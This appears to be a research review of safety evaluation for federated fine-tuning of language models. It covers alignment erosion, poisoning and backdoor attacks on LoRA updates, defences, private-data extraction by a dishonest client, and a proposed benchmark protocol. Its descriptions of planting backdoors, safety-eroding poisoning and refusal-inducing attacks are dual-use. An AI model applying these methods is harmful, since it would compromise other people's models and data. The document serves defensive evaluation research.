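The researchers who tested these defences simulated the whole federation, so they could read every client's data, updates and local model. Clients join a real federation because they don't want to give anyone that access. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) argues that privacy rules therefore let some failures go unnoticed, and that existing benchmarks are poorly suited to finding them.

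### Six silent failures

Oh and Bui consider clients that each adapt a pre-trained model to their own data by training a small set of extra parameters, such as LoRA matrices, which the server then averages. No client has to be malicious for the following failures to occur:

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Amplified bias | The model's scores for two demographic groups differ more after federated training than before |
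| Confidence miscalibration | The model is more confident than its accuracy on a client's data justifies |
| Fairness collapse | The shared model works much better for some clients than for others |
| Adaptation misalignment | Training on a narrow local task damages general abilities or safety |
| Out-of-domain degradation | A model adapted to one client performs badly on other clients' data |
| Alignment erosion | Safety, persona or factual reliability declines over many rounds while task accuracy stays high |

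They measure fairness collapse by the standard deviation of the model's scores across the $K$ clients:

$$\mathrm{Disp}(F) = \mathrm{std}\big(M(F,P_1),\dots,M(F,P_K)\big)$$

Here $M(F,P_k)$ is model $F$'s score on data like client $k$'s. Fairness has collapsed if this disparity is much larger for the aggregated model than for the pre-trained one, beyond what legitimate differences between clients explain. Oh and Bui do not set a threshold for how much larger it must be.

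Suppose a pre-trained model scores 70, 72, 68 and 70 at four hospitals, and the federated model scores 84, 82, 80 and 58. The mean has risen from 70 to 76, but the disparity, measured as the standard deviation of the scores, has risen from 1.4 to 10.5, and the fourth hospital's score has fallen by 12 points.

For alignment erosion, $S(F,c)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the model follows a behavioural rule $c$, such as refusing harmful requests. Each round starts from the previous round's average, so small losses can accumulate over $T$ rounds until

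$$S(F_{\text{agg}}^{(T)},c) \ll S(F_{\text{pre}},c)$$

If the score starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.004 per round, it reaches 0.50 after 100 rounds. On the 520 AdvBench requests, a loss of 0.004 is about two answers. An evaluator who compared each round only with the one before would probably miss such a small drop, so they should compare each round with the original model.

These formulas describe what could happen, but Oh and Bui ran no training experiments. They rely on earlier studies, including one in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to compromise a model's safety. The definition of erosion also assumes that the pre-trained model behaves well. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B learned most of its refusals during federated training, so a problem in that training would appear as a smaller gain in safety rather than as erosion.

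### Twelve benchmarks compared

Oh and Bui rated how well six federated benchmarks (LEAF, FedScale, FLamby, FedLLM-Bench, FLHetBench and PFLlib) and six centralised ones (HELM, BIG-bench, DecodingTrust, JailbreakBench, TrustLLM and HarmBench) cover these failures. A "direct" rating means the benchmark's official scripts report the relevant measure. A "partial" rating means users can derive it from the standard outputs with little extra work, or that it covers only some tasks.

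| Failure | Federated benchmarks: direct / partial | Centralised benchmarks: direct / partial |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | 0 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| Confidence miscalibration | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Fairness collapse | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
| Adaptation misalignment | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Out-of-domain degradation | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Alignment erosion | 0 / 1 | 4 / 1 |

No single framework appears to cover both system performance and model behaviour. Federated benchmarks mostly measure performance, while centralised ones measure behaviour but assume direct access to the model.

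Oh and Bui acknowledge that the ratings involve interpretation and may be subjective. JailbreakBench and HarmBench, for example, count as direct measures of alignment erosion, but erosion is a decline over time, so an evaluator would have to run them repeatedly during training. The review also leaves out the poisoning benchmarks because its definition of silent failures excludes attacks. In practice, when refusals decline, a server operator cannot tell from the score alone whether an attacker or unsafe data from honest clients caused the drop.

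### What the server can still test

Privacy conflicts with safety testing less than Oh and Bui suggest. Even with secure aggregation, the server holds the shared model after every round and can run any public test on it. Ye et al. and Tao et al. both scored shared models on AdvBench this way, and FedLLM-Bench includes several tests from centralised research. The lack of a combined framework is therefore partly a software gap, which someone could fill without access to private data.

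The server cannot test personalised models that clients keep to themselves, or any model's behaviour on private inputs. This affects the six failures to different degrees:

| Failure | What the server can test on the shared model | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | Answers to public prompts about different groups | Bias in personalised models or on clients' own inputs |
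| Confidence miscalibration | Confidence on public questions with known answers | Overconfidence on specialised private data |
| Fairness collapse | Only rough substitutes, such as public tests in several languages | The disparity itself, which depends on each client's data |
| Adaptation misalignment | General ability and safety before and after training | Damage to personalised models |
| Out-of-domain degradation | Public tests from several fields | How one client's model performs on another client's data |
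| Alignment erosion | Harmful requests after each round | Erosion in personalised models |

The server cannot detect fairness collapse or out-of-domain degradation as Oh and Bui define them, because both definitions use clients' private data. It can detect the other four in the shared model, at least on public inputs.

Clients could help measure fairness collapse by testing the shared model themselves. The standard deviation of their scores requires only the sum of the scores and the sum of their squares, which secure aggregation can provide. In the hospital example, these sums are 304 and 23,544, so the mean is 76 and the variance is 23,544/4 − 76² = 110. The square root of the variance gives the disparity of 10.5 without revealing any hospital's score. However, the server wouldn't learn which hospital the model serves badly, and a malicious client could report a false score.

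Clients with free-text data would also need a judge to grade answers, and sending private answers to an outside language model would expose the data that federated learning is meant to protect. In *FedEval-LLM*, He, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose evaluation models that need neither labelled test sets nor external tools. They report that the models' grades agree strongly with human preferences, so local grading may be feasible.

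Secure aggregation prevents the server from testing each client's update separately. Without it, the server can add each update to the frozen model and run AdvBench on the result, which would reveal a local model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Defences that inspect each update

FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates, but most robust aggregation rules depend on the individual values. In the earlier example, the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −10 add up to −5.8 and have a median of 1.0. Five updates of −1.16 have the same sum but a median of −1.16. A server that receives only −5.8 cannot tell these cases apart, so it cannot calculate the median or find the outlier.

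*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* noted in 2019 that a server can approximate the geometric median with a few secure sums, but that it was unclear which other rules were compatible with secure aggregation. The newer defences are also difficult to combine with secure aggregation because they rely on individual updates. FedGraph compares clients' updates with one another, and Safe-FedLLM classifies each client's LoRA update.

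A benchmark that gives a defence this access measures how well the defence works when clients let the server see their updates. Such updates can reveal training data, especially when there are few clients. A hospital consortium that requires secure aggregation couldn't run the defence in its ordinary form, however well it scored. The consortium could still use the repair by Ye and colleagues, which needs only the combined model. Most test suites also assume an honest server, and *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that cryptographic checks against a dishonest one are still resource-intensive for language models with billions of parameters.

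### Combining privacy with inspection

#### Averages of small groups

One compromise is to reveal averages of small groups instead of individual updates. Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, place clients in random groups, use secure averaging within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) uses a similar method.

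Grouping works only with many clients and few attackers, because one attacker can spoil a whole group's average. If ten clients, three of them malicious, form five random pairs, the attackers end up in three different pairs two thirds of the time, contaminating three of the five averages. Grouping is useless with the three participants per round in Ye and colleagues' design, because splitting them leaves at least one client alone, which exposes its update, and keeping them together leaves the server nothing to compare.

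#### Proofs about hidden updates

Clients can also prove that an update meets a condition, such as a maximum length, without revealing the update. With *EIFFeL* (2021), 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, trained an MNIST classifier to the accuracy of an unpoisoned model, at 2.4 seconds per iteration.

Such proofs can require clients to send a lot of data. In *RoFL* (2021), a client with 262,000 parameters sends 75 MB to prove that its update is short enough, 72 times as much as without protection. At the same ratio, the 14 MB LoRA update in the experiments on Llama3.1-8B would grow to about 1 GB. With three clients per round, they would send about 300 GB over 100 rounds, more than the 200 GB that Flower's leaderboard allows for a whole run. Probabilistic checks greatly reduce the overhead of a variant that limits each parameter separately.

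Limiting the length of updates would probably do little against the safety attack by Ye and colleagues, because the attackers' unaltered updates need not be unusually long.

#### Robust rules on encrypted updates

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The system needs at least two servers, one of which must be honest. For Krum, clients multiply their encrypted updates by the same secret number $r$. The servers calculate the squared differences between the encrypted updates, then decrypt the results together. Every squared distance is $r^2$ times its true value, so the order is unchanged and Krum selects the same client. If $r$ is 3, scores of 0.02 and 239.81 become 0.18 and 2,158.29.

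The masked values may reveal more than intended. In the FLTrust version, the servers decrypt each parameter of a client's update after multiplying it by $r$ and by the corresponding entry in the server's own reference update. The server knows the reference, so it can divide it out to obtain the client's update up to a common scale factor. This step appears to disclose the update's direction, although Kasyap and colleagues give proofs of confidentiality. *zPROBE* (2022) criticises an older system, BREA, for a related leak. BREA shows the server the distances between updates, so a server colluding with a single client could expose every update.

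The cost of PRoVeFL depends heavily on the rule. This table gives the communication in gigabytes for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers:

| Clients | Length limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |

If communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters, Krum on a LoRA update with 3.41 million parameters would need about 3.8 GB of communication for ten clients and 440 GB for 100. The largest model in the experiments had 818,000 parameters. Kasyap and colleagues report that their system is up to 100 times as fast as Prio and ten times as fast as ELSA, two earlier systems, but these comparisons used a simple limit on the size of updates rather than Krum or the trimmed mean.

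Encryption is feasible with larger models. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) combines encrypted aggregation with LoRA and pruning for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It protects clients from a curious server, but detecting poisoned updates is a separate problem.

#### Trusted hardware and checks by clients

A server can also process updates inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the server's operator cannot read. The hardware produces a signed report that identifies the running program, so clients can check the program before sending anything. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes secure aggregation on such hardware, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a deployment that runs Python scripts across several such environments.

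In principle, a hardware-protected program could run Krum or a LoRA classifier on the individual updates and release only the combined model. Clients would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program instead of the server's operator. This may be the most practical option for a language model, because the defence would not have to work on encrypted updates.

*FedDetox* filters data on each client's device, so the server never has to inspect it. A small classifier, trained to imitate a larger safety-aligned model, finds unsafe examples and replaces their answers with refusals. This suits honest clients with toxic data, but an attacker who controls the device can switch the filter off.

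### Private data in the shared model

Secure aggregation hides updates from the server, but every client still receives the shared model, which may reproduce text from other clients' data. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this text one dishonest client could recover.

Four clients fine-tuned Llama models for 60 rounds, with each client running 200 training steps per round. The main experiments used emails from Enron employees, and each client used every example only once. The attacker saw the shared model after each round but no other client's update. In one test, the attacker generated 30 texts without any information about the data. In another, the attacker gave the model the first 80% of each of 100 training emails and had it complete the rest.

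The researchers compared the output with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The table gives results for the completion test, where "near-perfect" means a score above 0.95 out of 1:

| | 1B | 3B | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect completions, rounds 1–10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Near-perfect completions, rounds 51–60 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
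| Mean ROUGE-L, all rounds | 0.130 | 0.162 | 0.181 | 0.191 |

Leakage increased with training and with model size, but the 13B model is from an older Llama generation, so the models differ in more than size.

Reviewers also checked names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates and links in the best 30% of completions. The 8B model got 44 of 118 details right after round 60 (37%), compared with 14 of 84 after round 3 (17%). The 1B model got 32 of 101 right after round 60 (32%), and its difference from the 8B model at that round could be due to chance. These percentages would be lower if they covered all completions.

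A stronger attack compares the shared model before and after a round. It favours words that have become more probable, because they may come from the data that clients used in that round. This increased leakage from the 8B model by 13.4% in the completion test, according to the results section, although the introduction gives 21.4%.

Knowing 80% of a private email gives the attacker a considerable advantage, and the attack worked less well when the attacker knew only 30%. Some of the exact matches came from automatic order confirmations and company-wide announcements, whose wording is not very secret. But the attacker also recovered phone numbers and other personal details. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) similarly studies how one client can extract others' personal data.

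#### What protection costs

Guo and colleagues tested four ways to reduce leakage:

| Method | Effect on leakage | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Low for the 1B and 3B models; still rose for 8B and 13B | Slower learning; the small models' training error stayed high |
| Differential privacy | Much lower; less noise meant more leakage | Higher training error |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Lower, especially with a stronger penalty | Higher training error |
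| Starting from a safety-aligned model | Lower, but still present | Not reported |

LoRA is already standard in federated fine-tuning, so the main results probably overstate the leakage in a typical system. The loss of utility is also uncertain, because training error is a poor measure of usefulness. Memorising phone numbers lowers a model's training error but does not make it better at answering questions.

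#### The case for a fourth score

A model can have a high MT-1 score, refuse every AdvBench request and contain no backdoor, yet still complete a patient's phone number from its training data. None of the three existing scores measures this leakage, so it needs a separate score. In a benchmark, the evaluator knows all the training data and can count how many private details an attacker recovers.

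The count of recovered details needs a baseline, because a model may output common phrases, or public emails from its pre-training data, even if it never trained on the client's data. The best baseline is a model trained the same way but without the affected client. If an attacker recovers 37 of 100 details from the full model and 12 from the baseline model, the client's participation accounts for the other 25.

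The score would also show when a defence improves one property but worsens another. For example, differential privacy lowers leakage, but noise added for privacy weakened the defences in the Blades experiments.

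## What a joint evaluation suite has to fix, and how to score it

Published defences are hard to rank because each research group chose its own models, attacks and measures. A joint suite would fix these choices in advance for every defence. Two benchmarks for finished language models already address a similar problem, and a federated suite could adopt their solutions.

### HELM and HarmBench as models

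*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 language models under the same conditions. Its benchmark, HELM, has 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of these scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96%. HELM also measures up to seven properties in each scenario, including accuracy, robustness and toxicity, and covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and property. This reveals weaknesses that can't be seen from accuracy alone. On questions about stories, for example, TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%, but this dropped to 38.9% when the inputs contained small changes such as typos.

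*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) standardised the testing of refusals, for which earlier papers had used at least nine different setups. It compared 18 methods of eliciting harmful answers on 33 models and defences. The length of the model's answer, which earlier papers had not standardised, changed attack success rates by up to 30%, so *HarmBench* fixed it at 512 tokens. No attack or defence was effective in every case, which is a good reason to include several of each.

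Both benchmarks start from a finished model. A federated suite also has to fix how evaluators train the model, and most combinations of attack and defence need their own training run.

### The protocol

The following settings would address the main problems in the published tests:

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Base models | Two, from different families, that refuse most harmful requests after a clean run |
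| Clients | Ten, all in every round, with one even split of the data and one natural split |
| Attacker share | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| Attack families | Untargeted attacks, backdoors, safety attacks and attacks that cause refusals |
| Adaptive attack | One for each defence |
| No-attack run | One for each defence, split and seed |
| Safety prompts | A public set for development and a held-out set for scoring |
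| Over-refusal | Harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones |
| Judges | Fixed versions, instructions and answer length |
| Seeds | At least three per setting |
| Access | A declared list of what the defence may see |

#### Models and clients

A suite needs more than one base model because the same defence can succeed on one and fail on another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, planted a backdoor in several small models and then tried to remove it by training on 50 refusals, all without federated learning. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B but rose from 82% to 88% on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. The test had only 50 requests, so the rise could be chance, but the difference between the models is far too large to be.

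The models also have to refuse most harmful requests after a clean run, since an attack can't lower a safety rate that is already near zero.

With ten clients and at most three attackers, Krum's guarantee applies as long as every client takes part in every round. If Krum then fails, the cause can't be a random draw of clients. Full participation needn't require more client updates than the design by Ye and colleagues, because 30 rounds with ten clients produce as many as 100 rounds with three. A pilot run would have to check whether the shared model can learn the task in 30 rounds.

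The suite should also fix the initial values of the LoRA matrices. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their probe assumes clients start from the random seed used to train the probe, which may be difficult to guarantee in a real federation. They add that a probe trained for one base model may work poorly on another. One run with a different seed would show how much such a defence depends on a shared seed.

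When clients have their own test data, the evaluator has to decide how to average their scores. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that few studies state which weights they use. Suppose hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 examples have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 40%. Weighting by the number of examples gives an average of 82%, while equal weights give 70%. Chai and colleagues recommend weighting by data because this matches the training objective and keeps tiny clients from dominating the result. But the 82% average doesn't show how poorly the model works for the third hospital, so the suite should also report the lowest client score.

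They also recommend comparing federated training with two baselines: local training and training on all the data in one place. If the federated model is no better than local training, clients have no reason to take part, however well the defence works.

#### Attacks

Ten attacks could cover the main families:

- three safety attacks, using BeaverTails, harmful answers from a language model, and harmful answers mixed with ordinary conversations
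- three backdoors, using an artificial trigger, an ordinary word, and enlarged updates
- two untargeted attacks, sign flipping and ALIE
- one attack that makes the model refuse ordinary requests
- one adaptive attack

The suite needs the refusal attack because tests with harmful requests cannot detect it. In their fine-tuning survey, Li and colleagues tested one such attack, AutoPoison, on three models. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the models refused 24% to 27% of ordinary instructions.

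Before including an attack, the evaluator should confirm that it works against an undefended model. Otherwise, a defence may appear to stop an attack that would have failed without it. BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, had a success rate of almost 100% on GPT-2 in its original paper. In the survey's tests on newer models, its success rate was never above 40% and was close to zero in three of six cases.

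The suite can fix the resources available for the adaptive attack, but not the attack. An independent team could develop it using the defence's code and, say, 20 trial runs. The defence's designers shouldn't develop the attack alone, because they benefit if it fails. Since each defence would face a different adaptive attack, the results belong in a separate column from those for the nine common attacks.

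#### Runs without attackers

Most training runs may have no attacker, so operators need to know how much a defence reduces utility in that case. Tao and colleagues report attack-free results for FedAvg but not for their defences. Their probe wrongly flags some honest updates, and nobody can tell how much this reduces utility without an attack-free run for each variant.

After applying a defence against backdoors, evaluators should test harmful requests both with and without the trigger, because the defence can remove the model's remaining refusals. When Li and colleagues tried to repair the backdoored Llama-3.2-3B base model by training it on refusals, the attack success rate on requests without the trigger rose from 10% to 100%.

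#### Harmful and harmless requests

A safety score is more convincing if the designers of a defence have never seen the test requests. Mazeika and colleagues split their 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing. They prohibit researchers from tuning attacks or defences on the test set, or on requests with the same meaning. Several earlier groups had optimised their methods for the same measure they reported.

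Collections with different names may not be independent. In *UnifiedBench*, de Sá, de Senna and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another public collection, were already in AdvBench or HarmBench. HarmBench's 200 standard requests are modelled on earlier datasets, including AdvBench. HarmBench's 100 contextual requests would be a better held-out set for defences developed on AdvBench, because each comes with specific background information. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), realistic contexts of this kind make attacks substantially more successful.

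The collections also classify harm differently. HarmBench has seven categories, JailbreakBench has ten and AdvBench has none, so a safety rate for "cybercrime" in one has no exact equivalent in another. De Sá and colleagues looked for shared categories in NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute. They report that it includes misuse as a class of threat but does not divide it into specific harmful behaviours, so they created seven categories of their own and sorted 810 requests into them. Evaluators who adopt the NIST terms would describe attacks the same way, but they would still have to agree on which requests to test.

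The suite must also count refusals of harmless requests. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Suppose two models each refuse 95 of the harmful requests, but the first refuses 5 of the harmless ones and the second refuses 60. Their safety rates are identical, but subtracting the harmless refusals from the harmful ones gives 90 for the first and 35 for the second. A model that refuses everything gets 0. One hundred harmless requests are enough to detect a gap this large but not a small one, because at refusal rates near 50%, the 95% margin for the difference between two models is about 14 percentage points.

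#### Judges and seeds

If a company updates or withdraws the model that serves as a judge, new scores may no longer be comparable with old ones. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated an attack designed to make models write negatively about Joe Biden. The original study had reported 44.5% negative answers. In the repeat, around 70% of answers were positive and none were negative. They used GPT-5.1 both to write the poisoned examples and to judge the answers, whereas the original study had used two older models. Either change could explain the reversal.

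Evaluators should therefore use safety judges whose weights they can store, and keep every answer so that another judge can score it later without new training. They can also average the scores of several judges to reduce the influence of any one. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) uses three judges from different developers, because a judge may give higher scores to models similar to itself and some requests to a judge fail.

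The judge itself also needs testing. Mazeika and colleagues check judges on three kinds of unusual answer: those that refuse at first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that doesn't answer the request. The keyword rule in Ye and colleagues' design would generally misjudge all three, because it only looks for refusal phrases.

Three seeds are a bare minimum. In the CHORUS experiments, the standard deviation of an undefended attack's success between seeds was as high as 28.5 points. At that level, the average of three runs has a standard error of 16.5 points. With ten runs, the number Chai and colleagues use in their utility tests, the standard error falls to 9 points.

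#### What a defence may see

Evaluators should score defences that work with secure aggregation separately from those that need individual updates. Defences that need extra data would form a third group, which includes FLTrust, which uses clean examples, and Safe-FedLLM, which uses labelled attacks. Evaluators can compare scores directly only within a group, because a higher score in another group may reflect access to more information.

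### The number of runs

Ten attacks, eight defences, three attacker shares, two splits and three seeds make 10 × 8 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,440 training runs. The baselines add 180 runs for the attacks without a defence, 48 for the defences without an attack, and 6 for the clean baseline. The total is 1,674 runs for one base model and 3,348 for two.

Tao and colleagues report that one run of Safe-FedLLM on Llama3.1-8B took 2 hours and 40 minutes to train. If each run takes that long on one graphics card, the 1,440 runs need 3,840 GPU hours, which is 160 days on one card or 20 days on eight. The original HELM study took about 19,500 GPU hours, so the federated grid is feasible for a large laboratory but would be difficult for a small research group, especially with two base models.

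Using fewer test questions would save less work than it does in centralised benchmarks, where most of the work is generating answers. Xu and colleagues limit each scenario to 1,000 questions, and Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) released *HELM Lite*, a lighter version of the whole benchmark. In a federated suite, halving the 520 AdvBench requests would not reduce the training, but it would increase the margin of error near 50% from about 6 to 9 points.

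Testing in two stages would save more. The screening stage runs all ten attacks against each defence on both splits, with a 20% attacker share and one seed, for 160 runs. The full test then uses only the three attacks that did the most damage to each defence, with all three shares, both splits and three new seeds. This adds 432 runs, for a total of 592, or 41% of the full grid. New seeds are important because an attack may have looked strong in the screening partly by chance. The main risk is that an attack outside the top three would have done more damage at another attacker share.

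Some defences don't need their own federated training. The repair by Ye and colleagues starts from a finished model, so an evaluator can apply it to the models from the 180 undefended runs. Chai and colleagues suggest that designers of methods that change only one property can also avoid repeating work by referring to earlier results for the other properties, provided they show that these stay the same.

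Cutting the number of seeds is less advisable, because AlignIns looked excellent with two seeds and useless with a third.

### Measuring recovery

Safety rates from different settings are difficult to average because the attacks do different amounts of damage. One solution is to calculate how much of the lost safety a defence restores:

$$R = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}$$

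A recovery of 0 means the defence made no difference, and 1 means it restored the clean result. On Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat and the BeaverTails attack, the keyword safety rate was 90.77% in the clean run, 51.73% under attack and 88.85% with Safe-FedLLM's Step-Level variant. The recovery is therefore 37.12/39.04 = 0.95. The table applies the same calculation to other results from Tao and colleagues:

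| | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Level | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Client-Level | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Shadow-Level | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

Shadow-Level has the highest mean and Step-Level has the best worst case, but these differences are too small to support a ranking. On WildChat, Step-Level's lead over Shadow-Level comes from six of the 520 requests. The choice of clean run has a larger effect. Using the lower of the two clean WildChat results, 82.31%, raises Step-Level's recovery from 0.88 to 0.95 and Shadow-Level's from 0.85 to 0.91. The clean baseline should therefore be an average over several seeds.

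The formula is also unstable when an attack does little damage. If the clean rate is 85% and the attacked rate is 83%, raising the defended rate from 84% to 86% changes the recovery from 0.5 to 1.5. Evaluators should calculate recovery only when the attack clearly lowered the score.

Recovery can also far exceed 1 if the defence includes safety training. Under the BeaverTails attack on WildChat, Ye and colleagues' repair using data from an external model has a recovery of 2.25 by MD-Judge. Measured against a clean model with the same repair, the figure is 1.12. The suite should report both values, because the second alone would make a defence that also damages clean models look better than it is.

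Finally, recovery does not work for utility, because an attack may leave utility unchanged or improve it. On LMSYS-Chat, where the BeaverTails attack raised MT-1, Shadow-Level's score gives a meaningless recovery of −0.04. A ratio to the clean score is a better measure for utility.

### Combining the scores

The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues sorts evaluation into six groups: attack effectiveness, utility, safety and alignment, detection, defence evaluation protocols, and supplementary methods. It defines common measures for the first three. For defences that repair a finished model, it compares each measure before and after the repair. A federated suite could make the same comparison for every defence. Detection rates help to explain a result but shouldn't count towards the score, because a defence can restore safety without identifying any attacker.

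#### Separate columns and the non-dominated set

Separate columns lose the least information, but readers must then choose a defence without a ranking. One way to shorten the list is to remove any defence if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining defences form the non-dominated set.

With the keyword safety rate and MT-1 as the two measures, Shadow-Level is the only defence left on LMSYS-Chat, because it scores highest on both. On WildChat, Client-Level, Shadow-Level, Residual and Multi-Krum remain. Step-Level drops out because Client-Level is both safer and more helpful. Multi-Krum stays because it has the highest MT-1 score, 4.30, even though it was slightly less safe than no defence. The method therefore needs a minimum standard for safety. It also rules out fewer defences as measures are added, since almost every defence will be best at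 something.

#### Averages and weighted sums

A weighted sum gives a complete ranking, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose each defence's score combines its worst safety recovery with its lowest ratio of MT-1 to the clean score. These values are 0.88 and 0.72 for Step-Level and 0.85 and 0.98 for Shadow-Level, so Shadow-Level ranks higher unless safety has more than about 89% of the weight. The choice of weights hardly matters here, but it could decide the order of two defences with closer scores.

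Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of different units but causes others. HELM originally used the mean win rate, the share of competitors that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) compares this to a Borda count, a voting method. Xu and colleagues later replaced the mean win rate with the mean score, because the win rate depends on which models are compared and small changes in scores can reverse the order of models.

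The Safe-FedLLM results show that a method's win rate depends on which competitors are included. Under the keyword rule, Step-Level and Shadow-Level each win one of the two settings, so both have a win rate of 50%. Adding the clean baseline to the comparison leaves Shadow-Level at 50% but lowers Step-Level to 25%, although neither method's results have changed.

#### FedEval's radar charts

FedEval, an evaluation platform by Chai and colleagues, converts several properties to points and displays them in a radar chart. A method gets five points for effectiveness if it is within 1% of centralised training, fewer as the gap widens, and none if it doesn't beat local training. "Robustness" in these charts covers uneven client data, slow devices and dropouts, but not poisoning.

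The rules in FedEval's *Benchmarks* for security would not work for a joint suite. They award points according to how much information the server receives, without testing an attack:

| What clients send | Privacy | Security against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0 | 5 |
| Readable updates after one round of local training | 1 | 4 |
| Readable updates after several rounds of local training | 2 | 3 |
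| Compressed updates, or updates with noise for differential privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Updates under secure aggregation | 4 | 1 |
| Updates under homomorphic encryption | 5 | 0 |

The two scores always add up to five. FedAvg gets the same security score with Krum as without it, since the clients send the same information in both cases. FedEval describes the charts as an initial attempt, with these scores to be revised after more attack experiments.

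The efficiency formula also appears to contain an error. A method less efficient than the baseline receives $e^{1-P_b/P_a}$ points, where $P_b$ is the baseline's measurement, such as running time, and $P_a$ is the method's. A method that takes twice as long as the baseline therefore gets 1.65 points, more than the baseline itself, which gets 1, or a method that is 10% faster, which gets 1.4. Swapping $P_a$ and $P_b$ in the exponent would give the slow method 0.37 points, which is probably what the developers intended. A mistake like this is hard to notice in a finished chart, so a suite should publish the original measurements alongside the scores.

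#### Worst case and utility floor

For security, the worst case over attacks is more informative than the mean because an attacker can choose the attack. A defence that stops nine attacks completely and fails against the tenth has a mean recovery of 0.9, but an attacker who knows this will use the tenth. However, a single unlucky run can determine the worst case, so evaluators should average over seeds before taking the minimum, and report the uncertainty.

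A utility floor prevents a defence from gaining safety by making the model useless. Suppose a defence must keep at least 90% of the clean MT-1 score in every setting. On WildChat, the clean score is 4.17, so the floor is 3.75. Shadow-Level passes with 4.10, but Step-Level fails with 3.02. The pattern of scores suggests that Step-Level's MT-1 columns are swapped. If so, its true score is about 4.0 and it passes.

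The floor also has to allow for chance. The two clean runs on LMSYS-Chat differed by nearly 7%, so a floor at 95% of the clean score could exclude a harmless defence.

How these choices affect the comparison between the two variants is clear from the BeaverTails results:

| Scoring rule | Step-Level | Shadow-Level | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery, keyword rule | 0.92 | 0.94 | Shadow-Level |
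| Mean recovery, MD-Judge | 0.990 | 0.984 | Step-Level |
| Worst recovery, keyword rule | 0.88 | 0.85 | Step-Level |
| Worst recovery, keyword rule, with Qwen2.5-7B added | 0.26 | 0.85 | Shadow-Level |
| Lowest MT-1 relative to clean run | 0.72 | 0.98 | Shadow-Level |

The range of test conditions can matter more than the scoring formula. Replacing the judge or the mean changes which method wins, but by margins that could easily be chance. Adding a second base model has a much larger effect. Step-Level recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety on Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat.

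A reasonable procedure is to exclude defences that fall below the utility floor or refuse too many harmless requests, then rank the rest by worst-case recovery. Defences whose uncertainty ranges overlap should share a rank. The utility floor and the refusal limit depend on the use, so the suite should let users change both and recalculate the ranking. A hospital consortium, for example, might accept more unnecessary refusals than a company that trains a coding assistant.

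### Tuning to the test

The strongest objection to a fixed suite is that researchers will design defences to pass it. If all ten attacks are public, a defence can learn to recognise them without becoming better at stopping new ones. Safe-FedLLM already comes close to this, since it trains its probe on examples from the same datasets the attackers used. HarmBench's rule against tuning on the test set helps only if researchers follow it, because the test requests are public.

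Hidden attacks would make such tuning harder. Researchers would submit their code to an independent organisation, which would run it against attacks they have not seen. For one defence and one base model, the full set of attacks takes 180 runs, or 480 hours on a graphics card, so someone would have to pay to run each submission.

Scores reveal some information even about hidden tests. Suppose a group submits 20 equally good versions of a defence, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, by chance. The organisers would have to limit the number of submissions or repeat the final test with new seeds.

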